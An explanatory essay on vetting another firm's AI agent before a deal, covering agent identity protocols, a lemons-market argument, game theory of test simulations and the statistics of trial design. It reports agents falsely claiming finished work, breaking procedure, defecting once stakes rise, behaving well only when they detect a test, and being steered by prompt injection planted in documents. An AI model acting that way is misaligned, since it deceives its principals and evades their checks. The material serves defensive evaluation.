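# Testing a counterparty's AI agent before doing business with it

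## What would a firm want to know about the other side's AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, together with the software, instructions, tools, memory and permissions that let it act in several steps. Firms now hire agents from suppliers, and some have begun to buy, sell and negotiate through them. The counterparty is the other firm in a deal, whether it supplies the agent or acts through it. Testing a counterparty's agent means finding out how it is likely to behave before committing money, data or authority to the deal. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for.

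An insurer might hire a supplier's agent to turn the documents customers send in into structured records. The insurer would give the agent medical letters and bank details, and pay claims based on what it extracts. Or a company that needs server hardware might give its own purchasing agent a budget of $20,000. In an online marketplace, that agent would agree on quantity, price and delivery with a supplier's sales agent over a few days.

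The server purchase is an illustration from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department. Buyers already use agents in this way. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still answered for the suppliers in August 2026. The use of agents is further along in document processing, and the report describes a growing trade in agents that suppliers rent out as a service.

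### The parts of an agent

An agent uses a model to plan a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. Everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour is its configuration, including instructions, tools, data sources, memory and limits. Permissions (what the agent may spend, read, change or sign) are also part of the configuration, but they deserve separate attention because they often sit in a separate system under different staff.

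Changing only the model behind an agent can change the price. In the office market described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a broken folding bike sold for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and for $38 when it ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same seller and buyer.

A change of configuration can matter as much. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that receives a plain-text request for a trip to Sydney. The request doesn't specify a departure airport or cabin class, so the agent relies on its usual assumptions and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the same agent receives the request as a form with those fields empty, it asks for the missing details.

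As for permissions, suppose that partway through the server negotiation the buyer's staff realise the limit should have been $10,000 and correct it in the company's access system. The purchasing agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. The same model with the same instructions would have stopped if the surrounding software had checked the limit again before committing.

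So a test result applies to a particular combination of model, configuration and permissions. Any of these can change while the product's name stays the same. Even if a supplier truthfully says which model it uses, the firm still needs to know the configuration and permissions.

### Four questions that "trust" runs together

A firm would first want to know who is responsible for the other side's agent, because little else is worth asking without that. If a buyer orders servers that never arrive, for example, it needs to know which company to pursue.

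A firm would want to know what the agent has authority to commit its principal to. A sales agent can offer a delivery date that nobody at the supplier approved. Even an approved offer can go wrong, because the two firms' systems may define fields with the same name, such as "deadline" or "authorised", differently.

Performance is how well the agent does its job. The insurer would want to know how many records are correct, for which kinds of document, and whether the agent produces the same record when given the same letter twice. The company buying servers wants the sales agent to be accurate about stock and delivery, but doesn't want it to be good at bargaining, because the company would then pay more.

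A firm would also want to know whether the agent deals honestly and whether outsiders can manipulate it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that report work as finished when it is not, and agents that build up a clean record over small deals and defect when the stakes are highest. Outsiders usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as though it were an instruction from the principal. A claimant could hide such text in a medical letter. A sales agent that strangers can steer is a risk to the buyer, even if the buyer could also exploit it, because it may leak the buyer's data or pass a planted instruction on to the buyer's own agent.

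Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A large, solvent company can use a careless agent, and an accurate agent with full authority can still bluff about how many other customers are waiting.

### What identity schemes and listings leave out

Most of the working infrastructure deals with identity and authority. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025 because shops' fraud filters tend to block automated visitors, including the legitimate shopping agents of real customers (Visa, 2025). An approved agent attaches a digital signature to its request. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant rebuilds the signed string from the request and checks it against the agent's public key. A match shows that the request came from a Visa-approved agent and that nobody altered it on the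 way. The message can also carry the agent's intent to view or buy a specific product, data on whether the shop already knows the consumer, and payment details. In *From bot to buyer*, Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, summarized the scheme as checking whether the agent has authority to engage, which consumer is behind it, and whether it can pay.

That is useful but narrow. Authority here means permission to shop and the means to pay, which is much less than a sales agent's power to promise a warranty. The merchant learns very little about the agent's performance or conduct. VentureBeat reported that Visa vets agents against "trust and reliability standards" before it issues a signing key, so approval implies that someone checked the agent. But the merchant learns only that the agent was approved, not its error rate or how it was tested.

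A listing of what an agent can do may not show how likely it is to succeed. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. The operator publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address, which the calling agent reads to decide whether to send work. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the caller sees the card and the task's progress, but not the other agent's model, tools or memory. A card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. Each skill on it has a name, a description, keywords and sample requests. Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviours the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the format has no field for how likely.

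Operators can sign their cards to show who published them and that they haven't been altered. But Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) stress in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card may still be full of false claims. A provider can write "94.7% accuracy" in the description without any evidence. Public cards are also scarce. The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. This undercounts actual use, since firms can exchange cards privately or through registries, but a buyer could hardly compare providers using so few public cards.

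The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, has a similar limit. A tool's provider can attach four yes-or-no labels to it, such as whether the tool only reads data. The protocol's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints and warn that a provider could mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Proposals for labels about trust and sensitivity were still drafts in March 2026.

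There is no technical barrier to including evidence in an agent's listing. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) gives working code for a registry on Amazon's cloud whose records include evaluation scores, updated after each round of tests. Searching the registry returns only agents that have reached published status. The scores are meaningful because whoever maintains the registry also controls the testing, whereas only the seller vouches for a public card.

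### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of what happens in a market where every seller can describe its product in the same glowing terms, with used cars as his example. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies that account to AI agents.

Suppose careful suppliers' agents get a task right 92% of the time and careless suppliers' agents 55% of the time, which are the values Mittal uses. Buyers see only the advertisement. If some wording did persuade buyers that an agent was reliable, careless suppliers would copy it, since copying costs nothing, and the wording would stop meaning anything. Buyers therefore expect the average. With a share λ of careful suppliers, the average is

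λ × 0.92 + (1 − λ) × 0.55,

or 73.5% when half the suppliers are careful.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a buyer pays $100 times the reliability it expects, and that being careful costs a supplier an extra $10 per job. Both kinds of supplier receive $73.50, so the careful one keeps $63.50 and would earn more by not taking care. As suppliers stop taking care, average reliability falls and the price drops towards $55. A careful supplier with better-paid work elsewhere leaves the market instead, which lowers the average for those who remain and may push out the next. If buyers could see quality, the careful supplier would receive $92 and keep $82 after the cost of care, compared with $55 for the careless one.

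Mittal proves the result for a simple two-type market and illustrates it with a simulation. Half the simulated suppliers start out investing in reliability, but within a few rounds almost none do. The simulation uses no language models and Mittal chose the reliability figures, so it is not evidence about real suppliers.

Economists proposed the same remedies for other markets with hidden quality: claims backed by evidence that others can reproduce, tests by the buyer or a third party, and a lasting reputation. Mittal's condition is that keeping up a false claim must cost the seller more than it brings in, which means more than $37 a job at the invented prices. This assumes that tasks have checkable answers and that sellers can't escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name.

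The argument is too bleak about how firms buy software today. The insurer will ask for references, write remedies into the contract and decline to renew if the work is poor. But those protections all depend on somebody noticing poor work, which may be harder with an agent than with a used car, since a car with a bad engine eventually stops. Mittal's example is a fluent contract summary that mixes up which party indemnifies which, with nothing to alert the reader. Errors also build up when agents pass work along. If three agents work in sequence, each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final result is correct only about 61% of the time.

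### Project Deal: who notices the weaker agent?

Anthropic's office market offers some evidence on whether people notice. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Each person's answers became the instructions for their own agent. The agents posted goods, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack channels, and no human could step in.

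Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants met afterward to exchange the goods. Anthropic told them which run it was only after they had answered a survey. In the real run, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

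In the mixed runs, the stronger model, Opus, did better on most measures. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, with Opus as the seller in one and the weaker model in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Replacing an Opus buyer and a weaker seller with the reverse would therefore raise the price by $5.13, about a quarter of the mean. The estimate may be somewhat high because the deals that closed were not a random sample. Opus agents were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

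Almost none of this showed up in the survey. Participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of trades Opus had made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. I would not expect a sample of 28 to reveal a modest ability to notice, so it seems safer to conclude that they could not reliably tell.

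Instructions about bargaining style had little effect on prices. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and buyers who did the same paid no less. The agents did follow style instructions. One haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as requested.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade used goods in a friendly setting, and nobody was trying to exploit anyone. Still, the result matters to a company whose purchasing agent faces a stronger sales agent. Anthropic could measure the gap because it ran the same goods through the market several times with different models. A company that sees only one finished deal can't make that comparison, and the deal will probably look fair.

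### Three settings, and the checks each allows

How much a firm can find out about the other side's agent depends largely on what governance the two sides share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

An organisation with authority over every agent can check nearly everything. It can read the configuration and logs, assemble the whole system in an isolated environment, and inject faults to see what breaks. The insurer may be in this position even though it hired the agent, because Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a vendor runs under the customer's authority as one the two deploy jointly. Whether it is depends on the contract. If the supplier keeps the agent on its own servers and can rewrite the instructions when it likes, the insurer has little real authority.

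When organisations deal under an agreed framework, such as a standing contract or a marketplace's rules, they can't see inside each other's agents by default, but the agreement can change that. It can set conditions on configuration and require each firm to disclose its model, take part in joint tests in a shared environment, and sign a record of what its agents did. The server purchase falls into this category. If the marketplace offers no shared environment, the buyer can build stand-ins for the sales agent, perhaps from copies of its own agent, and practise against those. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the result depends on guesses about how the real sales agent works.

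On the open internet, the two sides have no agreement and no third party vouches for either of them. A firm can verify a signature if the other side has joined a voluntary scheme, and it can send test questions. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but no amount of good behaviour shows that it lacks an ability its owner prefers to hide. A hostile counterparty can also behave well for as long as it thinks it is being tested. Reid and colleagues therefore advise treating every counterparty as untrusted, limiting what is at stake, and attacking one's own agent to see how it holds up. A firm can end up in this setting without choosing to, for example when a customer sends an agent to a service portal built for people.

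### The kinds of check

The checks differ mainly in how far the other side has to open up. From the least access to the most, a firm can choose among these:

- Reading documents: the firm studies the counterparty's listings, policies and answers to a questionnaire.
- Relying on a certificate: a third party has signed a statement that the agent or the firm met a stated standard at a stated time.
- Questioning the agent: the firm sends it questions and known-answer tasks, whose correct results the firm already has.
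- Running trial deals: the two sides go through a practice or low-stakes transaction so that the firm can see how the agent behaves.
- Identifying the model from outside: the firm compares the agent's outputs with those of the model the counterparty claims to use, in case it serves a different one.
- Demanding proof of what is running: the counterparty supplies evidence, from isolated hardware or a cryptographic proof, that a stated model or program produced the output.
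- Testing through a neutral party: someone independent holds a copy of the agent and runs the tests, so that the firm never handles the copy itself.
- Inspecting directly: the firm opens the configuration and runs the agent under its own control.

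## Does being able to test an agent first make both sides better off?

Testing can make both sides better off if the only obstacle to a deal is that the firm doesn't trust the other side's agent. In other situations, a test helps one side at the other's expense, and sometimes it leaves both worse off. Most of these results come from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), which studies games where one player can pay to simulate the other before acting. Here, that means privately running a copy of the other side's agent to see what it will do in the real deal.

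### A trust game with a test

In a trust game, one side decides whether to rely on the other, which can then cheat. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to place an order that a supplier's agent will handle. If the firm doesn't order, both sides get 0. An honest deal is worth 1 to each. If the agent cheats, the firm loses 1 and the supplier gains 2. The supplier decides in advance whether its agent will cheat, and the firm can't see the choice.

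Once the firm has placed the order, the supplier gets 2 by cheating and only 1 by being honest. The firm can work this out, so without a test it doesn't order, and both sides miss a gain of 1.

Suppose the firm can now buy a perfect test at cost c = 0.1. The test shows what the agent is about to do, and the firm goes ahead only if the agent is about to be honest. An arrangement in which the firm always tests and the supplier is always honest isn't stable. If the supplier were always honest, the firm would save 0.1 by skipping the test, and then the supplier would do better by cheating. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, both sides have to be a little unpredictable.

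Say the agent cheats with probability q. The firm's expected gains are

trusting without a test: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

testing first: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 − c = 1 − q − c

The two are equal when q = c, so the agent cheats 10% of the time. If it cheated less often, the firm would stop testing. If it cheated more often, the firm would test every time and cheating would earn nothing.

The supplier's payoffs determine how often the firm tests. An honest agent earns 1 whether or not the firm tests. A cheating agent earns 2 if the firm doesn't test and 0 if it does, so if the firm tests with probability t, cheating earns 2 × (1 − t) on average. Cheating and honesty earn the same when t is one half.

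The firm therefore expects 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the supplier expects 1, whereas both previously got nothing. Out of 100 such encounters, 90 are honest deals, and the firm catches five cheats and misses five.

| Cost of the test | How often the firm tests | How often the agent cheats | Firm expects | Supplier expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 1 |
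| 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 0.4 | 1 |
| above 0.5 | never | no deal | 0 | 0 |

How often the firm tests depends on how tempting it is to cheat, not on what the test costs. The cost determines how much cheating there must be before a test is worth buying. The temptation is larger in Kovařík and his co-authors' example. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company's AI assistant could either earn $25,000 for each side or take $150,000 for the company. A test costs her $7,000. She tests five times in six, and the assistant cheats 7% of the time. Her expected gain is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000.

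The result holds well beyond these numbers. Kovařík and his co-authors define a generalised trust game as one in which both sides would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the side that might be tested could commit to an action in advance. They prove that, except in some games with tied payoffs, a cheap enough test always adds an equilibrium that both sides prefer.

But making a test available allows a good outcome without ensuring it, because the old outcome can still occur. If the firm expects the agent to cheat at least 90% of the time, a test costing 0.1 isn't worth buying, because it would find an honest agent at most one time in ten. The firm then walks away without testing the agent, and the supplier has no reason to make its agent honest because it gets no orders either way.

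The 10% cheating rate is a feature of the model, not a forecast. The supplier in the model seems to cheat now and then to keep the firm interested in testing, since nobody pays to look at something they are already certain about. The same reasoning explains a 2004 result by Felix Várdy, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) describe in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. Várdy found that committing to a move first brings no advantage if observing that move costs the rival even a tiny amount and neither side randomises. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that real people are never so certain about each other's aims or rationality, and *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the advantage returns once players are less than fully rational. A firm that faces a mixture of careful and careless suppliers therefore has a reason to test even if none of them cheats on purpose.

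### When a test leaves someone worse off

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a test can never hurt the tester or help the tested side. Haggling over a price is close to this situation once both sides are certain to make a deal.

A test can hurt the firm that runs it, even if the test is free. Kovařík and his co-authors show this with a small game that can be applied to a negotiation. A seller can send a flexible agent or a stubborn one, and the buyer can hold firm or give way. The flexible agent is better for the seller whatever the buyer does, so a buyer that can't inspect the agent expects a flexible one and holds firm. The buyer gets 2 and the seller gets 1. If the buyer can inspect the agent first, the seller has a reason to send the stubborn one. The buyer would then get 0 by holding firm and 1 by giving way, so it gives way and the seller gets 2. The buyer does worse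 than if it had been unable to inspect the agent. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the same point about competing manufacturers, arguing that extra information harms a manufacturer only because its rival knows the manufacturer has it.

The 2023 paper gives an example in which simulation leaves both sides worse off. Two partners are considering a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The first would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The second could try to guess the password, but a wrong guess means jail, so it doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If the second partner could simulate the first, it would learn the password and take the money. The first partner would foresee this and decline the venture. The same problem arises with any agent that has to keep something secret for a deal to work, such as one that holds other customers' data.

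In some games, a moderately priced test is best. If the test is so expensive that the firm never uses it, the deal is unfair to the firm, and if it is so cheap that the firm always uses it, the deal is unfair to the supplier. In either case, the side treated unfairly will refuse to take part.

### When the test shows only probabilities

The perfect test in the example reveals the agent's next action. But a language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so two runs of the same agent on the same request can end differently. Running a copy repeatedly shows how often the agent cheats, but not whether it will cheat this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) reworks the theory for a tester who learns only the probabilities, and finds that much of the benefit of testing disappears.

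The trust game shows why. A firm that learns the cheating rate q will still go ahead as long as 1 − 2q is not negative, so it accepts any rate up to 50%. The supplier earns (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2 = 1 + q if the firm goes ahead, so it wants the highest rate the firm will accept and sends an agent that cheats half the time. The firm then breaks even on the deal but loses the 0.1 it paid for the test. The firm foresees this, so it doesn't test, and there is no deal.

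Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that whenever the tested side sees the tester's choice before acting, this kind of test adds no equilibrium that both sides prefer. The result is discouraging for ordinary purchasing, where a supplier normally sees the order before filling it.

The argument assumes that a firm does whatever looks best once it has the result. Suppose instead that the firm could commit in advance to rejecting any agent that cheats more than 1% of the time, perhaps through a purchasing rule that its staff can't waive. An agent that cheats half the time would then fail the test. With the same payoffs and a test costing 0.1, the firm would expect a payoff of about 0.78, nearly as much as with the perfect test. But measuring such a low rate of cheating takes several hundred runs.

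Testing helps again if the firm can vary how much it trusts the agent. In the 2024 paper's example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000 through his robot. An honest robot earns each of them $20,000, and a cheating one takes the whole sum. Alice can also trust the robot partially, by moving her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Honesty then earns each of them $10,000, and cheating costs her only $25,000. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen.

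Bob can no longer push the cheating rate up to the point where Alice only breaks even. If the robot is honest less than about 88% of the time, a test leads her to switch to partial trust, and Bob loses the larger deal. In equilibrium, with a test that costs $2,000, Bob usually sends a robot that is honest about 88% of the time, but 8% of the time he sends one that always cheats. Alice tests about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without testing. She expects to gain about $3,400 and he expects to gain about $17,200. Without the test, neither would have gained anything.

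For a firm, this means having a fallback that involves less than full trust but is better than walking away, such as insurance or a second supplier in reserve. The agent must not be able to see the fallback, or it could cheat only on the large orders. Full trust also has to be a good enough bargain for the supplier, or the supplier would settle for partial trust and cheat more.

The 2024 paper finds two other situations where learning only the probabilities can help. In one, the two sides have to agree on a way of working as well as trust each other. The other is the password problem, where the weaker test is better because Bob can let his robot choose a password at random, and a test that shows only probabilities wouldn't reveal the password.

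### Why the other side might welcome or refuse a test

A supplier in the trust game should welcome a test, because testing raises its earnings from 0 to 1. It has reason to make testing easier, for instance by documenting its agent or paying part of the cost, but only until the firm is willing to test. The supplier expects to earn the same amount at any testing cost between 0 and 0.5, so all further savings go to the firm. The supplier also can't solve the problem by paying for the whole test, because a fully subsidized firm would still be tempted to test carelessly and keep some of the money.

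The main commercial reason to refuse a test is that it can expose how far the agent will go in a negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent is selling a used Honda listed at $15,000, with secret instructions to accept no less than $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. A well-built agent won't answer, but a buyer with a private copy of the agent can still find the limit by making lower and lower offers to fresh copies until they stop accepting.

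In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much a principal could lose from such a disclosure. Liu ran simulated negotiations against a scripted counterparty and scored each agreement from 0, at the principal's limit, to 1, at the best terms a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the agent's messages, the average fell to 0.00. This is close to a worst case, since Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the limit and hold there. Still, the 17 language models in the study gave away the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, so some suppliers would protect little by refusing a test.

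Real language models make poorer use of what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents what the other side valued. The agents understood the information but did not reliably use it to get better deals.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of revealing price limits depends on the model. Two copies of the same model bargained over the price of a single item, knowing either only whether some price would suit both sides or each other's exact limit. Outcomes were scored from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. Revealing exact limits raised the score for GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut it for Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, revealing everyone's exact values cut the total gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from about 95%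 of the maximum to 64%, because they held out for prices that prevented good trades. These experiments revealed both sides' figures, so they don't measure the harm to a supplier when only its agent is tested. But they suggest that exposing limits can reduce the total gain as well as change how it is divided.

A test doesn't have to reveal so much. The two sides could agree to check only whether a workable price exists, or the supplier could replace its real limit with a made-up one for the test. The made-up limit protects the supplier, but it means the firm tests a slightly different configuration from the one it will deal with.

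A refusal to be tested is stronger evidence of dishonesty when few honest suppliers refuse. Suppose half of all suppliers have dishonest agents, and nine in ten of those suppliers refuse. If only one in ten honest suppliers refuses, a refusal raises the chance of dishonesty from 50% to 90%. If six in ten honest suppliers refuse, to protect their limits or trade secrets, the chance rises only to 60%. A firm can learn more from a refusal if it first offers a test that leaves those secrets out, because honest suppliers then have less reason to refuse.

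Agreeing to a test is weak evidence too. In the trust game, a cheat that gets caught earns 0, the same as with no deal, so it loses nothing by agreeing. Agreeing is stronger evidence of honesty when failing the test carries a penalty, such as a forfeited deposit or a report to other buyers.

### Where practice departs from the model

The 2023 results assume that the firm tests a faithful copy of the agent it will later deal with, but a supplier could hand over a different agent for testing or change the real one afterwards. The results also assume that the agent can't tell a test from a real deal. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that if the agent can tell, and cares only about what happens in real deals, passing the test is no evidence of how it will later behave.

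Either failure lets a cheating agent pass, but in the trust game a deal can still be worthwhile if the test catches enough cheats. Suppose it catches only 80% of them. The firm then has to test 62.5% of the time, the agent cheats 12.5% of the time, and the firm's expected payoff is 0.75, still a good result. But if the test misses more than half of all cheats, the agent does better by cheating even if the firm tests every time, so there is again no deal. A flawed test can therefore be almost as useful as a perfect one, provided the firm has some idea how flawed it is.

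The model also gives only one side access, whereas a supplier may want to test the buyer's agent in return. This leads to a regress if each agent's behaviour depends on what it sees the other do. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) propose that both agents watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, with a small chance of the chain stopping at each level. An agent that can't tell whether it is real or simulated has reason to behave well, because the agents one level up may be watching. They prove that this setup is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, which can sustain honest dealing but also lopsided bargains. They expect firms to use it only when both sides agree to it and expect to gain.

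## What can questions and trial deals show?

Almost any customer can question the other side's agent, set it tasks, negotiate with it for practice, and start with small orders, all without special access. What the customer learns depends on how well it designs these trials and how many times it runs them.

### Asking the agent about itself

An insurer considering a document-processing agent could ask it which file types it accepts, what it does when a letter has no policy number, and how often it makes mistakes. The first two answers are useful because the insurer can check them. The third is worth little because it is as easy to fake as the advertisements in Mittal's market. The supplier may have written the answer into the agent's instructions, and even an agent with no reason to exaggerate may have no record of its past errors.

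Models are also poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then examined each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

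The estimates barely separated good work from bad, so a firm couldn't fix the overconfidence by lowering every estimate. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the agents would have rated the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports slightly more favourable results. Every model tested was overconfident, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along. Newer models may judge their own abilities better, but a buyer could only find that out by testing them, and the tests would give the buyer the error rate without the model's own estimate.

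### Designing a trial

The insurer can use the letters its own staff processed last year as known-answer tasks. Before it runs any of them, it should decide what counts as a failure. A wrong digit in an account number sends money to a stranger, while a misspelled street name may not matter. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes critical checks, including the exact amount, the exact identifier, the currency and the period. The insurer could draw up its own list and count a record as failed if it fails any check.

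The firm should also set the pass mark before the test, since it could pass almost any agent by adjusting the mark after seeing the results. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to do this when an agent's high-scoring cases go straight through and the rest go to human reviewers. The researchers chose the cut-off score using one set of cases and fixed it before testing 375 others. They calculated a confidence limit only for the cases that went straight through, because they had assumed the reviewers' success rate rather than measured it.

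The insurer should draw the tasks at random from the real work, including the bad scans and the handwriting, rather than use the supplier's own samples. It should also check its answer key, since its staff will have made mistakes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, took more care than most. They planted one to four defects in each set of files they gave to agents. Beforehand, they confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. The second check guards against tasks that an agent can pass by raising false alarms.

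The insurer should then run each letter several times, because the same letter can produce different records. It should also vary how the request arrives, because that alone changed what the booking agent did in the earlier example. It could send the same job as a form, an email and a hurried note from a manager who wants to skip the usual checks.

Some of the letters should contain planted instructions. The insurer could add a line telling the agent to mark the claim as approved, or to copy a made-up reference number into the notes. The reference number is a good choice because it is harmless and easy to search for in the output.

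Other tasks should be impossible, such as handling a letter with no bank details or a claim on a policy that doesn't exist. The agent should report that it can't finish them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) shows why a trial needs cases like these. In one test, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a forged message saying that the return had succeeded. The agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Across the altered tasks, four of the six agents that worked from text declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

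### Scoring against records

The insurer should therefore score the trial by comparing the agent's records with the answer key and its claims with the logs. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. They checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had read even one distinctive line. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger models, left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and claimed a full review in 39 of them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

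Customer service agents make similar claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which the database showed whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Among the failed airline conversations, 45% ended with the agent announcing success, for instance by confirming a refund that didn't exist. The figure was 47% for retail but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checking discourages false claims, but the cause is uncertain because only one setting allowed it.

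Asking another language model to grade the conversations didn't solve the problem. Advani tried five models with several kinds of instructions. The best of them would have picked out the false success about 65% of the time when shown one false success and one real one. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The graders seem to have treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

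An agent can also break procedure and still produce a correct final record. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents broke procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark counted as successes, for example by skipping a required policy check. If procedure matters to the insurer, it needs the agent's log of actions as well as the final record. Ordinary access may not include that log, so the insurer should ask for it when arranging the trial.

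### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the agent gets every letter right. The failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails occasionally will sometimes get through a trial without failing. If it fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30.

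| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A buyer who wants to reject any agent that cheats more than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 runs. For a limit of 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a requirement of about 2,995 runs.

Each failure raises the number of trials needed to show that an agent's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software that learns to control machines, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 299, 473 and 628 trials.

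Demanding a perfect score can rule out good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. The firm could plan a longer trial from the start and allow a few failures. But it can't keep adding tasks until the result looks good, because the bound holds only if the firm chose the number of tasks in advance.

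The firm also needs more trials if it wants a separate guarantee for each kind of error. Suppose the insurer wants to be 95% confident that five kinds of error all have rates of at most 1%. A simple method is to allow a 1% chance of being wrong about each rate, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 459.

### When the trials aren't independent or representative

Three hundred runs aren't always 300 independent trials. If the insurer processes 30 letters ten times each, and the agent treats a given letter the same way every time, the insurer has run only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% rather than 1%. Repeating a letter shows whether the agent is consistent, but not how it would handle other letters. The fields within one letter aren't independent either, since one bad scan can spoil all of them.

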